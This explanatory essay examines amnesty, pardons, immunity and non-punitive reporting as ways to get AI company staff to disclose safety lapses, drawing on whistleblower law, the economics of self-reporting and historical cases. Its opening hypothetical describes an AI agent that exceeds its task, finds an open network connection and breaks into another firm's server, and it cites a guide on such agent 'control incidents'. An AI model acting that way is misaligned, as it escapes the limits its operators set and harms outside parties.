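# Amnesty and non-punitive reporting for AI company staff who raise safety concerns

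## What is an amnesty for safety reports, and whom does it protect?

An amnesty is a promise by an authority not to punish a class of past breaches, usually on conditions such as prompt and full disclosure. Governments have offered amnesties to rebels, tax evaders and owners of illegal weapons. Employers and safety regulators make similar promises to learn about mistakes, because the people who know most about an accident often helped to cause it. An AI company needs to work out how to get staff to disclose safety problems, including ones they caused, and what to promise them in return.

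In a hypothetical case, an engineer at an AI company prepares a test environment, a set of computers isolated from the outside world, for an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own). Company rules require her to cut the internet connection before the test. She opens it to install software, as most of her team does, and forgets to close it. Overnight, the agent goes beyond its task, finds the connection and gets into another firm's server. Staff notice the traffic in the morning and stop the test. The logs show an open connection and a shared team account. Only the engineer knows why the connection was open and that other environments may be open for the same reason.

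*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a voluntary guide from the US standards institute NIST and the security agencies NSA and CISA, has a term for such an event. It defines an "SI control incident" (SI stands for super intelligence) as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. According to the National Law Review, the guide's examples include an agent that exploits a weakness introduced by human error. If the engineer had remembered the connection at midnight and closed it before the agent found it, the event would have been a near miss, one that could have caused harm but did not, and probably nobody else would ever have known. The National Law Review also reports that the guide recommends that investigators verify key facts with humans, which depends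 on those humans being willing to talk.

The example resembles a real case. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece by an executive of the security company Mitiga, describes Anthropic test machines that were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner, although the models had been told they were in an offline simulation.

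Staff can often see a fault like this before anyone outside can. CNA reported in September 2026 that US law places no broad duty on AI developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. TechRadar lists long delays even in cases where an agent did reach outsiders. OpenAI notified Australia of a breach 84 days after it happened, and a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went unnoticed for 72 days. Anthropic's own staff seem to have missed the tip too, so insiders do not always see a fault first. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made the general argument in a 2024 open letter. Sherry's *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections* reports that they said of AI companies that staff are "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public". They were arguing for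 their own protection, but the later delays are consistent with what they wrote.

### Three people who might report

Suppose three people at the invented company consider coming forward. The first is a colleague who has watched the team skip the network check. He would be reporting other people, or the company. The second is the engineer, who would be making a self-report, in which a person discloses their own error or breach. The third is a researcher on another team who was puzzled by the shutdown, opened logs he had no clearance to read, and found the traffic to the outside server. He has committed an incidental breach, which means he broke a rule while finding or raising a concern.

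Whistleblower law mostly deals with retaliation, meaning harm done to a person at work because they raised a concern. The colleague's case fits this law well. Article 19 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) requires member states to prohibit a long list of reprisals, from dismissal and demotion to bad references, blacklisting and psychiatric referral. Under Article 21, a person who shows that they made a report and then suffered harm does not have to prove the motive. The court presumes retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had "duly justified grounds".

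In the engineer's case, the employer has such grounds because she left the connection open. This was a breach before anyone reported it. A ban on retaliation stops the company from punishing her for reporting, but she fears punishment for the breach itself. The directive does not protect her from that. Under Article 21(4), ordinary law still governs liability for acts that are unrelated to the report or that were not necessary for revealing the breach, and she did not need to leave the connection open to reveal anything.

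The SEC, the US securities regulator, pays awards to people who report violations, but its whistleblower rules contain a section headed "No amnesty", under which the programme's provisions "do not provide amnesty to individuals who provide information to the Commission". The SEC can bring a case against informants for their own conduct, though it undertakes to consider their cooperation. FindLaw's *No amnesty* gives the same wording as current in January 2025. The drafters clearly expected some informants to be wrongdoers, because the next section excludes any sanctions the whistleblower has to pay from the total used to determine whether an award is due.

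The researcher who read the logs falls between his colleague and the engineer. The SEC's rules forbid anyone to enforce a confidentiality agreement to stop a person from talking to SEC staff about a possible violation. They therefore cover one common kind of incidental breach but leave the underlying misconduct punishable. The European Union goes further by treating a reporter with reasonable grounds to think a disclosure necessary as not having broken a secrecy rule. The reporter is also not liable for obtaining the information unless obtaining it was itself a crime.

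An English case shows what can happen without such a provision. Michael Evans taught information technology at Bolton School and believed that pupils could break into the staff network. After getting permission to run a test, he disabled some accounts on the network from a pupil's computer to prove it. The school gave him a formal written warning. He appealed internally, lost, resigned and sued. The employment tribunal found that the school had punished him for a protected disclosure, although it held him one quarter to blame, partly because he had brought in a third party to decrypt passwords. The appeal tribunal disagreed because it considered the break-in an act of indiscipline separate from the disclosure.

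In May 2006, Lord Justice Sedley gave Evans leave to appeal in the Court of Appeal's *Bolton School v Evans*, saying that there are probably few cases in which an employer dismisses a whistleblower for anything other than what it genuinely believes to be misconduct. That description would also fit OpenAI's account of three dismissals in 2026, which the researchers concerned call pretextual in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Evans lost his appeal. According to the summary of the final ruling in *Bolton School v Evans*, the judges held that the warning was for his "irresponsible conduct" and not for telling the school that its system was insecure. Barnett's note for employment lawyers, *Bolton School v Evans* (2006), concluded that the law protected only the words in which Evans told his employer of the problem, and none of the surrounding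 circumstances. The ruling depended on the wording of one British statute. Evans might have done better under the later EU rules, provided that the way he got into the network was not itself a criminal offence.

Even the colleague, the best protected of the three, may not be covered by whistleblower law, a common problem in AI. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), an opinion article in favour of new legislation, cites the complaint in the 2024 letter that ordinary whistleblower laws cover reports of law-breaking, while the risks the signatories feared were not yet illegal. Skipping a network check, for example, may break only a company rule.

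### Five kinds of promise

People use "amnesty" and "immunity" loosely for arrangements that differ in what they forgive and when. The table compares these arrangements, with whistleblower protection in the last row.

| Arrangement | What it forgives | When it is available | What it would do for the engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amnesty | A class of past breaches, for everyone who meets the conditions | Before anyone comes forward | The company announces that staff who report an unsealed environment by Friday will face no discipline; she reports and qualifies |
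| Pardon | A particular offence by a named person | After the offence, at the discretion of whoever grants it | She confesses, and the head of research decides to forgive her |
| Use immunity | Nothing; it bars the use of a person's own disclosure against that person | Before the person speaks | The company may not rely on her account, but may discipline her on other evidence |
| Non-punitive reporting | Reported errors and hazards, within stated limits | At all times, under a standing policy | The policy already applied on the night she forgot the connection |
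| Whistleblower protection | As a rule nothing, though some laws excuse an incidental breach | By law, once a report meets the legal conditions | She can contest a punishment for speaking, but not one for the open connection |

The timing matters as much as the scope. Unless somebody negotiates a pardon beforehand, the engineer has to confess before she knows whether she will be pardoned, so she carries the whole risk of a refusal. Under an amnesty, she can read the conditions and decide whether she meets them before she speaks. However, an amnesty covers only past conduct, so it doesn't protect an engineer who forgets a connection the week after the deadline.

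Non-punitive reporting closes that gap by covering future errors. It therefore needs limits, or a person could be careless and then file a report to escape the consequences. Many organisations set these limits through a policy known as just culture, under which they excuse honest errors, correct risky habits, and punish recklessness or intent. The engineer made an honest error when she forgot to close the connection, but opening it in the first place was a risky habit that she shared with her team.

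Use immunity is the easiest of the five to overestimate. The company promises not to use the engineer's words against her. It can then check the building's entry records, find that she was the only member of the team at work that evening, and dismiss her on that evidence without breaking the letter of its promise. The company has to specify in the promise whether it also covers evidence that investigators would never have looked for without her account.

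### Four separate choices

A company that announces "an amnesty" still has four decisions to make. It can mostly make them independently, but some combinations are impossible. For example, it can't record a finding in a reporter's file if nobody knows who the reporter is.

The most obvious decision is whether to waive penalties, and which ones. The engineer will think of dismissal first, but a promise of "no disciplinary action" would still leave her manager free to mark down her appraisal, move her to duller work or pass her over for promotion. All three appear in some form on the European Union's list of reprisals. A waiver can also be partial. If the company promises only to take her cooperation into account, as the SEC does, she has reason to expect a lighter penalty but can't know how much lighter.

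Next, the company must decide whether to keep a fault record, a written finding that a named person was at fault, stored where it can affect that person later. The word "amnesty" comes from the Greek for forgetfulness, and in one traditional definition an amnesty erases the offence from legal memory along with the penalty. A scheme can also waive the penalty but keep the finding of a violation on file, as the American aviation scheme does. Evans's school did not dismiss him, but he resigned after failing to get a written warning removed. Sedley called the warning a "blot on his record". The engineer's equivalent would be a line in her personnel file stating that she broke the network rule. It won't affect her this year, but it may do her considerable harm when a promotion panel reads it, or when she makes a second mistake and the company no longer treats her as a first offender. The company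 has good reasons to record the open connection, the shortcut behind it and the other environments to check, but most of that record would be just as useful without her name.

A fault record can also discourage other people from reporting. If her teammates learn that she came forward and now has a mark against her, they may keep quiet about their own open connections. This is called a chilling effect, in which people who were not punished stay silent because they saw or heard that others were.

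Protection also depends on who may use the report, and for what. The engineer might talk freely to a safety team that wants to seal the other environments, but less freely if the same document goes to her manager, a regulator or the firm whose server the agent entered. The company's promise can bind its own managers, but does not by itself bind a court or a government agency. The National Law Review expects the new federal definitions to shape what litigants ask companies to hand over, and advises companies to run incident investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, to preserve legal privilege. Privilege may keep the engineer's account from the company's opponents, but it does not stop her manager from seeing it.

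The remaining decision is who learns her name. The recipient of a confidential report knows who made it and withholds the name, while nobody knows who made an anonymous report. Either protection can be temporary. Under the SEC's rules, a person can submit information anonymously through a lawyer but has to reveal their identity before the regulator pays an award. Either kind of report would give real protection to the colleague who saw the team skip the check, since several people could have seen the same thing. The engineer gains much less, because only she knows why the connection was open. Any report that explained it would point to her even without her name, so her protection would depend on what the company had decided about the penalty and the record.

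## When does a promise of leniency lead people to report?

Suppose the engineer cares only about her own position. If she stays silent, the company has a probability p of tracing the open connection to her, and would then impose a penalty S. Her expected penalty for staying silent is therefore pS. If she reports herself, she faces a smaller penalty, r, for certain, so she does better to report when r is less than pS. With a 10% chance of detection and a penalty of 100 units, the expected penalty for silence is 10, so she would report if the penalty for doing so were below 10. These figures and the ones that follow are illustrative, not estimates for any real company.

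Even under this simple condition, some offers that sound generous are too small to get people to report. If a company halves the penalty for people who confess, the engineer faces a guaranteed penalty of 50 if she confesses and an average penalty of 10 if she doesn't. The company would have to cut the penalty by more than 90% to change her mind.

### Leniency that keeps deterrence

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed that an authority can offer a lower penalty for confessing without encouraging the offence. In their model, each person can gain some private benefit by doing something harmful. The authority checks people at random, so an offender is caught with probability p and then receives a penalty S. Without self-reporting, a person commits the offence when the benefit is at least the expected penalty, pS. If the authority lets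 people confess for a penalty equal to pS, or slightly less, the expected penalty barely changes. Almost exactly the same people commit the offence, but they all report it afterwards.

Suppose a company has 1,000 staff, 200 of whom break the network rule, and checks one person in ten. It makes 100 checks and can expect to find 20 of the breaches. If it sets r just below 10, all 200 rule-breakers come forward, and it has to check only one in ten of the other 800. It then makes 80 checks and knows about 200 open connections instead of about 20. The proof is about the 20 saved checks, but a company trying to prevent accidents would probably care more about the 180 extra connections.

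Working independently, Arun Malik also found that self-reporting could achieve a given level of compliance more cheaply. His paper, *Self-Reporting and the Design of Policies for Regulating Stochastic Pollution* (1993), studied pollution that depends partly on chance. Kaplow and Shavell thought the logic also applied to employers, for example when staff admit to drug use or petty theft. They noted that in practice authorities often give people who report themselves only a modest reduction in penalty, even when detection is far from certain.

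Kaplow and Shavell's model makes strong assumptions: people know p and S, they treat a certain loss of 10 as equivalent to a one-in-ten chance of losing 100, checks always identify the guilty, and a person who reports loses nothing beyond r. Kaplow and Shavell relax some of these assumptions. People who dislike risk would accept a certain loss of more than 10 to avoid the gamble, so they are easier to persuade to report. If checks miss half of the guilty, the average penalty for staying silent falls to 5, so r must fall too. Handling many reports may also cost more than the scheme saves, and no offer will lead someone to report a connection she doesn't know she left open.

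The authority also has to keep checking people who do not report, which is hard to sustain. If every guilty person confesses, all the remaining checks fall on innocent people. A company that pays for checks and never finds anything will be tempted to make fewer of them, and once staff notice, they will be more tempted to stay silent. Gerlach (2013), in *Self-Reporting, Investigation, and Evidentiary Standards*, analysed an authority that cannot commit itself to investigating. In his model, stronger incentives to report go with less investigation, and violators are certain to report only if the authority offers full amnesty. He also found such schemes inefficient when the act is very harmful. This result is awkward for AI companies, but the model covers people who choose to commit a violation, unlike the engineer who forgot.

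### The cost of a record and of a doubtful promise

Now suppose the company waives the penalty, so that r is zero, but puts a fault record in the engineer's file. Let k be the harm that record would do her later. Any record that would follow detection is already part of S. She now reports only if r + k is smaller than pS. If k is 15 and pS is 10, she stays silent even though the company would impose no penalty for reporting. Managers could promise in good faith not to discipline anyone who reports, receive no reports, and conclude that there was nothing to report.

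The company could keep k as a deterrent, but it would still have to hold k below 10 or pay the engineer to report. If k must stay at 15, the payment has to be worth more than 5.

Now suppose k is zero but the engineer doubts the promise. She thinks the company will keep it with probability q and will otherwise impose the full penalty of 100. Her expected penalty for reporting is then (1 − q) × 100, which is less than the 10 she expects from staying silent only if q exceeds 0.9. More generally, q has to exceed 1 − p. The size of the penalty, S, doesn't affect this condition because raising it makes silence and a broken promise worse in the same proportion. The company therefore can't make up for distrust by threatening a harsher penalty for silence. If she expected a penalty of only 50 if the company broke its promise, but still 100 if it detected her silence, q would only have to exceed 0.8.

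Small defects also add up. If she trusts the promise at 95%, her doubt counts 5 against reporting, and a fault record that counts another 6 is then enough to keep her quiet. Her decision depends on her own estimate of q, which she will base largely on what has happened to people she knows.

The table shows how the two thresholds move with the chance of detection, keeping S at 100 and r at zero.

| Chance of detection without a report | Average cost of silence | With a fully trusted promise, she reports if the fault record costs less than | With no fault record, she reports if the chance that the company keeps its promise exceeds |
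|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 10 | 10 | 0.9 |
| 1% | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |

The bottom row roughly describes the engineer's position after a near miss. A faint worry about her file, or a 2% suspicion that her manager would break his promise, would outweigh everything she had to fear from staying silent. A partial promise is therefore least likely to work for near misses, although a company can learn from them about a weakness before it has caused any harm.

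Staff also differ in how likely the company is to catch them. Suppose that reporting carries a penalty of 15 for everyone, counting the record. A self-interested person whose name is in the logs and who has a 40% chance of being caught will report, but one who used a shared account and has a 5% chance will not. Innes (2000), in *Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement When Violators Have Heterogeneous Probabilities of Apprehension*, found that the best scheme under these conditions draws reports only from some of the violators at high risk of being caught. This is acceptable for deterrence, and even useful, because these people would otherwise face excessive expected penalties. It is a serious limitation for a company that wants to learn what it doesn't already know, because the reports will come disproportionately from people it was more likely to catch anyway. A large number of reports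 is therefore weak evidence that the company is learning about hidden problems. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, raised a related doubt about the US Environmental Protection Agency's leniency for firms after finding that the typical violation disclosed under it was relatively minor.

### Motives other than penalties

The engineer may also care about what a future agent might do with an open connection. In the earlier case, reporting left her worse off by 15 and silence by 10. If staying silent would also trouble her as much as a penalty of 8, silence would leave her worse off by 18, so she would report. Concern about harm can therefore make up for a flawed promise of leniency, and it will do so more often when staff understand what their information could prevent.

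Loyalty to her teammates can still keep the engineer from reporting. To explain why the connection was open, she has to say that most of her team does the same thing. If exposing them adds 5 to the burden of reporting, the total rises to 20 and she stays silent. The company could reduce this burden by extending the same promise to her teammates, or by asking her which environments need sealing without asking who opened them. Loyalty to the company, or to colleagues who might run the next unsafe test, would instead make silence harder for her.

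She would feel ashamed if she confessed and also if she were exposed. Suppose confessing would embarrass her as much as a penalty of 4, and exposure as much as a penalty of 20. If she stays silent, she has only a one-in-ten chance of being exposed, so shame adds 4 to the expected penalty for reporting and 2 to the expected penalty for silence. This makes her slightly less likely to come forward, even though she would find exposure far worse.

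With all these motives included, she reports when the penalty, the record, disloyalty to her team and the shame of confessing together weigh less than the average penalty for silence, her concern about harm and the shame she risks by waiting. Nobody can measure most of these quantities, and almost any decision could be explained after the fact by adjusting them. The condition is more useful for predicting whether a policy change will make people more or less likely to report than for predicting how many will.

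### When people expect forgiveness

A promise of leniency can encourage people to commit breaches they would otherwise avoid. Suppose that leaving a connection open all week would save the engineer time worth 6 units to her. An average penalty of 10 would deter her. But if she knows that anyone who reports faces no penalty, she can leave the connection open, report it on Friday and still gain the 6 units. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the expected penalty for an offence is the smaller of r and pS, so when r is zero, everyone who stands to gain from the offence commits it. Their result supports a large reduction in the penalty for people who confess, but not a standing amnesty for deliberate breaches.

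An unexpected amnesty that covers only past breaches avoids this problem because staff have already made the decisions it forgives. The problem returns if they come to expect another amnesty. Governments that repeat tax amnesties run the same risk.

Even a reduced penalty that looks correctly set can weaken deterrence, because people often learn more about their chances of being caught after the act. Suppose an engineer is thinking of breaking a rule that carries a penalty of 100, and the logging system is equally likely to be on or off. Her chance of being caught is 20% if it is on and zero if it is off, so her overall chance is 10% and her expected penalty is 10. The company now offers a penalty of 10 to anyone who reports. She can break the rule and check the logs before deciding whether to report. If logging was off, she stays silent and faces no penalty. If it was on, she reports and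 accepts the penalty of 10 instead of an expected 20. Her expected penalty for the breach has fallen from 10 to 5, although the company set r equal to the original pS.

Feess and Heesen (2002), in *Self-Reporting and Ex Post Asymmetric Information*, worked out the general form of this effect, showing that the option to report later raises the rate of violations if the authority does not increase its enforcement effort. But self-reporting still increased welfare in their model, even when they required the authority to keep violations from rising. Feess and Walzl (2006), in *Heterogeneity and Optimal Self-Reporting*, added that the best discount gets smaller as the odds of detection vary more between violators, at least when those odds are spread evenly over a range.

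Some economists recommend full amnesty for staff. Angelucci and Han (2015), in *Self-Reporting Schemes and Corporate Crime*, modelled firms in which an employee can benefit from an act that harms both the employer and society. They found that leniency for employees who confess could strengthen deterrence overall, even though it makes the act more tempting to them, and that full individual amnesty was best when employees were neutral towards risk. However, in their model a public authority grants the amnesty, while the employer writes contracts that either prevent the act or tolerate it. An AI company offering its own amnesty would both grant the amnesty and be responsible for preventing the breach, so the finding may not apply.

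*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, a study of voluntary disclosure to regulators, found that firms that disclosed violations and committed to self-policing later improved their compliance. This is some evidence that disclosure need not be accompanied by carelessness. However, firms that volunteer for such a commitment may have been planning to improve anyway, so the finding doesn't rule out that leniency made other firms careless.

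### Slips

The engineer was not weighing a benefit against a penalty when she forgot to close the connection, so the threat of a penalty could not have prevented the slip at that moment. Punishment can affect a slip only through the precautions people take beforehand.

Leniency can also weaken that incentive, but only slightly in a case like hers. Suppose that a five-minute checklist would cut her chance of forgetting from 10% to 2%. If she expects an average penalty of 10 for each slip, the checklist lowers her expected penalty by 0.8. A promise of full leniency removes that benefit. The loss is small because the company would rarely have caught her, so forgiving a slip gives up an average penalty of 10 rather than the headline penalty of 100. She would still have other reasons to use the checklist, such as not wanting to cause an accident.

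Penalizing someone for an event they could not have prevented deters nothing and discourages them from reporting it. But the same penalty may be the main thing that stops people from deliberately breaking a rule. A company that applies one value of r to both kinds of event will either discourage reports of slips or fail to discourage shortcuts. Using separate values is difficult because many events, like the engineer's, are partly unavoidable and partly deliberate.

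The company also gets a better chance to limit the harm in return for the deterrence it gives up. *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement* (Innes, 1999) considers violations that can be cleaned up afterwards. Firms that report always do the clean-up worth doing, while firms that stay silent do it only if they are caught. Kaplow and Shavell's basic model lacks this benefit, because in it the harm has already happened by the time anybody confesses. The benefit matters a great deal to the engineer's company, because other environments may still be open. If sealing them is worth far more than 0.8 units of lost care, forgiving the slip is worthwhile.

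### Waiting for a better offer

A report loses much of that value if it arrives a month late, and the prospect of more leniency can encourage delay. Suppose the company imposes a penalty of 5 on people who report, and the engineer thinks there is a 40% chance that it will announce a full amnesty next month. If the chance of detection in the meantime is 1%, her expected penalty from waiting is about 4, with 1 coming from the risk of detection and just under 3 from the penalty she may still face when she reports. This is less than the 5 she would face now, so she waits. If the chance of detection during the month were 3%, her expected penalty from waiting would be nearly 6, and she would report now. Rumours of a more generous policy can therefore stop people from reporting under the existing one, particularly where checks are rare.

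A firm can gain by delaying disclosure even when it doesn't expect a better offer later. A firm that discovers a leak has a financial reason to stay silent for a while, even if the leak was not its fault, because silence puts off the costs that follow, according to *How to make firms disclose environmental violations* (2018), from the business school ESMT Berlin. In *Inducing Environmental Disclosures* (2016), Wang, Sun and de Véricourt looked for the cheapest way to overcome this incentive when hazards arise at random and only the firm knows about them. Their solution combines scheduled inspections with a reward for disclosure, which may be a payment or a reduced fine. The reward is highest just after an inspection, falls until the next one, and then returns to its highest level. It falls at a rate tied to what the firm would gain by delaying, so waiting brings no advantage.

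An AI company could copy this by checking its test environments on a fixed date each month and offering the best terms to people who report soon after each check. The checks would have to be fairly reliable, because if they often missed open connections, staff could stay silent during a check and wait for the best terms to return. In the model, less accurate inspections have to be more frequent.

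Kaplow and Shavell also favour better terms for early reports, but for another reason. When the police know a crime has happened but have little evidence about who did it, p is low and the discount has to be large. As evidence builds, p rises and a smaller discount is enough. For the engineer, p might be 1% at midnight, 10% when staff notice the traffic in the morning and 50% once somebody pulls the building's entry records. The discount needed to get her to report falls from 99 to 90 to 50. If the company offers the same terms throughout, they will be either too strict at midnight or more lenient than necessary later.

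When several people share a secret, the company can also make each of them worry that another will report first. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Ordered Leniency* (Landeo and Spier, 2018) found that giving the most lenient treatment to the first wrongdoer in a group to report creates a race that speeds up detection and strengthens deterrence. This suits a group that has agreed to hide something better than it suits the engineer's team, because most of the team picked up the same bad habit and the company wants to hear from all of them. A teammate who learns that two colleagues have already reported may decide that he has missed the good terms and keep quiet about an environment that only he knows is open.

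## How have pardons and amnesties been used to obtain disclosure?

The Athenian amnesty of 403 BC did not require most of the people it protected to disclose anything. After Athens lost a long war to Sparta, a Spartan-backed group of rulers called the Thirty took over the city, killed at least 1,500 people and tried to seize their property. Democratic exiles fought their way back, and the two sides agreed to terms, which survive in a history from Aristotle's school, translated in Livius' *Aristotle on the Thirty*. Everyone received a general amnesty for past events except the Thirty and a few other groups of officials, including the men who had run the prison.

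Even these officials could qualify if they submitted accounts of their time in office, as Athenian officials normally did. The people with the most to answer for therefore had to explain themselves in court, while their followers did not. Cases of killing and wounding stayed outside the amnesty and went to trial under the traditional law. Rubinstein (2013), in *The Athenian Amnesty of 403/2 and the 'Forgotten' Amnesty of 405/4*, thinks the officials had no protection until they consented to an examination, and doubts Carawan's reading that the agreement never excluded them. Rhinon, who had taken office under the oligarchy, submitted his accounts under the democracy. Nobody brought a complaint, and the Athenians promptly elected him general. His was an easy case, however, because he had helped to negotiate the peace.

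Many people who had fought for the Thirty did not believe the promise at first. They planned to move to Eleusis, a nearby town set aside for them under the agreement, but put off registering until the last few days. A politician called Archinus closed the list early to keep them in Athens, where they stayed unwillingly until they recovered their confidence. When a returned exile began to violate the amnesty, Archinus persuaded the council to execute him without trial. The ancient author exaggerates in claiming that nobody ever broke the amnesty again. A few years later, the Athenian politician Andocides was on trial and complained, in a speech in the Perseus online collection, that his accusers were doing what the settlement was supposed to prevent. He had an obvious interest in reading it broadly, but his trial shows that the promise still needed defending.

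Athens had dealt with records more thoroughly two years earlier. Andocides quotes a decree of 405 BC, proposed by Patrocleides, which restored the rights of public debtors and of citizens who had lost them for supporting an earlier oligarchy. Officials had to cancel the names in every public record of the offence, and magistrates had three days to produce any copies. Anyone who secretly kept a copy, or maliciously brought up the past, faced death. The decree excluded exiles and anyone the courts had condemned for homicide, massacre or attempted tyranny. In terms of the earlier calculation, the aim was to reduce the harm from having a fault on record to zero.

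The settlement of 403 left returning democrats with some of their losses. Rubinstein explains that they could recover their land and houses, but had to compensate the buyers to recover movable goods that the regime had confiscated and sold. Two democratic leaders knew who had listed their property for confiscation but did not sue.

### Accomplices who gave evidence

English courts offered leniency mainly to learn about other people's crimes. In an old procedure called approvement, a person charged with a capital offence confessed and accused an accomplice. The accuser had a right to a pardon if the court convicted the accomplice, but was condemned if it acquitted the accomplice. Because his life depended on the verdict, the accuser had more reason to be convincing than to be accurate.

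By the 1770s this procedure had given way to a looser practice, which Lord Mansfield described in *Rex v Rudd* in 1775. If accomplices confessed the whole truth and testified fairly against the others, the courts would stop the prosecution against them. They had no legal right to a pardon, only an "equitable title" to a recommendation for the King's mercy.

Margaret Caroline Rudd gave magistrates information about two brothers, Robert and Daniel Perreau, and a set of bonds forged in the name of William Adair. The magistrates accepted her as a witness, but she was later charged herself, including over a £5,300 bond on which Sir Thomas Frankland had lent money. Her lawyers argued that she should not be tried. According to The Newgate Calendar's *Margaret Caroline Rudd*, eleven judges agreed that an accomplice who had made a full and fair disclosure ought not to be prosecuted for the offences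 confessed, but nine of them thought her own statements did not qualify her for this treatment.

The judges gave two reasons. First, she had not really confessed to anything in her statements. She said that one brother had asked her to imitate Adair's handwriting and that the other had forced her to do it by threatening to kill her. The two statements also contradicted each other. The judges reasoned that she had no claim to favour if she had suppressed the truth, and that no jury could convict her if she had told all of it. Second, Frankland's charges were unrelated to what she had told the magistrates, so her disclosure could not protect her against those charges. The trial went ahead in December 1775, and the jury acquitted her.

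These reasons would lead to different rules in a company. An engineer might report that she forgot to close a connection but not that she habitually opened it. Under one rule, she would be protected for the lapse she reported but could still be punished for the habit. The other rule would remove all her protection because of the omission. This harsher rule gives her more reason to tell everything, but it also gives honest people reason to worry about what they might forget, particularly when describing a long night from memory.

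American courts adopted the English practice, and with it the question of who could make the promise. In the *Whiskey Cases*, decided in the U.S. Supreme Court's October 1878 term, Chicago distillers said they had agreed with the district attorney in December 1875 to testify truthfully about a conspiracy involving revenue officials, plead guilty to one count and stop contesting one forfeiture case. In return, the government would drop its other tax claims and penalties. The distillers said they had kept their side, but the government still sued them for double taxes and forfeiture of their property.

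Lower courts sided with the distillers, but the Supreme Court held that a district attorney had no authority to make such a contract. At most, a witness in their position could ask for his trial to be postponed while he applied to the president for mercy. The distillers may therefore have disclosed everything and received nothing enforceable in return.

The same opinion describes a more useful feature of the practice. Before deciding whether to call an accomplice as a witness, a prosecutor would interview him on the understanding that anything he said would remain strictly confidential. The interview committed neither side, and the accomplice could find out whether his information was worth a deal before he risked anything on it. The engineer does not have that option if she can only file a report or stay silent.

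### The editor who refused a pardon

In December 1913 the *New York Tribune* published an article about a customs investigation under the headline "Glove Makers' Gems May Be Customs Size". A federal grand jury investigating whether someone at the New York Custom House was leaking information called the paper's city editor, George Burdick. He refused to name his sources, saying his answers might incriminate him.

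President Woodrow Wilson tried to remove that ground. In February 1914 he signed a full and unconditional pardon for every federal offence Burdick "has committed or may have committed" in connection with the article or anything else the grand jury might ask him about. Prosecutors handed Burdick the pardon when he next appeared, but he declined it and again refused to answer. The district court fined him $500 for contempt and, when he refused again, ordered the marshal to hold him until he complied.

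The Supreme Court reversed that judgment in *Burdick v. United States* (1915). Justice McKenna relied on an 1833 case about a mail robber named Wilson. President Jackson's pardon had spared Wilson from execution, but Wilson told the court that he did not wish to use it against another charge. The Supreme Court ruled in that case that a pardon takes effect only if the recipient accepts it. Burdick could therefore refuse his pardon and keep his right to stay silent. The Court did not decide whether a president may pardon someone before conviction.

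McKenna also considered why someone might refuse a pardon. A pardon, he wrote, "carries an imputation of guilt; acceptance a confession of it". An innocent person might reasonably risk a penalty rather than accept that disgrace. By contrast, he called statutory immunity noncommittal because it protects witnesses without implying that they did anything wrong.

Burdick may have refused the pardon more to protect his sources than to avoid disgrace. The government wanted him to name them, and a pardon for him would not have protected them. If so, no leniency towards Burdick alone could have changed his mind. The engineer's loyalty to her team could likewise lead her to stay silent if only she is offered leniency.

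Later courts have limited McKenna's remark about guilt. According to the extracts in Syfert's *Biddle v. Perovich* (1927), the Supreme Court declined in 1927 to extend the reasoning in Burdick to another clemency case, and treated a pardon as part of the constitutional scheme, not a private favour. A federal appeals court dealt with the remark directly in the case of Clint Lorance, an army officer convicted of murder by a court-martial for ordering his platoon to fire on three Afghans. Lorance accepted a presidential pardon in 2019 but wanted to keep challenging his convictions. The trial court held that by accepting the pardon he had confessed and given up his right to do so.

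In *Lorance v. Commandant* (2021), Judge Ebel rejected the view that accepting a pardon is a legal confession. He wrote that McKenna had been discussing how a pardon looks to other people, and that no federal court before this case had treated acceptance as a legal confession. Presidents have pardoned people because they believed them innocent, and have pardoned the dead, who cannot confess. Lorance had maintained his innocence throughout, and the pardon did not require him to admit guilt.

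The pardon could still harm Lorance despite the ruling. It had released him from prison, but it had not restored his rank, back pay or veterans' benefits, and his convictions remained on record. He was studying law and feared that the convictions would keep him out of the profession. In PolitiFact's *Does getting pardoned equal a confession of guilt*, the law professor Brian Kalt says that the legal claim about confession rests on a misunderstanding, but that a pardon can still make someone look guilty to the public.

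The wording of an employer's form largely determines whether staff must admit wrongdoing to receive amnesty. If an engineer has to sign a statement that she "violated network policy" to qualify, the company is requiring a confession. It could learn just as much about the danger by asking her what happened, when, and which other environments might be affected.

### Testimony without forgiveness

Immunity was a better tool than a pardon for a witness like Burdick, because it takes effect whether or not the witness accepts it. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors may compel a witness to give incriminating testimony if they are barred from using the testimony, or any evidence derived from it, against that witness. If they later prosecute the witness, they must prove that their evidence came from a source wholly independent of the testimony.

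That burden of proof gives the witness much more protection than a mere promise not to quote them. If the engineer's company adopted the same rule, it could rely on the building's entry records only after showing that it had obtained them without using her account. A cautious company would save and date its other evidence before speaking to her.

The rule can also cause a later prosecution of the immunized witness to fail. Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran–Contra affair, testified to Congress under immunity on national television. A jury later convicted him, but an appeals court set the convictions aside in 1990 because prosecutors had not shown that his testimony had no influence on their witnesses.

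### Draft offenders who stayed away

Two American presidents offered clemency to men who had avoided service in the Vietnam War, on very different terms. In September 1974 Gerald Ford announced a programme for draft evaders and military deserters. They had to apply by a deadline, reaffirm their allegiance to the United States and, in many cases, do up to two years of civilian service. Deserters who completed the programme could exchange their undesirable discharge for a new "clemency discharge", but it brought no veterans' benefits, and any employer who saw it could tell what the holder had done.

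Most of the eligible men never applied, even after Ford extended the deadline. Some thought the war was wrong and that they had done nothing that needed forgiving, so they saw the oath and period of service as an admission of guilt. They could also compare these terms with the unconditional pardon Ford had given Richard Nixon eight days before announcing the programme. Others did not know they qualified, because much of the publicity concerned exiles in Canada, although the programme also covered men living at home with a conviction or a bad discharge. Those men's punishment was largely over, and clemency offered them little they could use.

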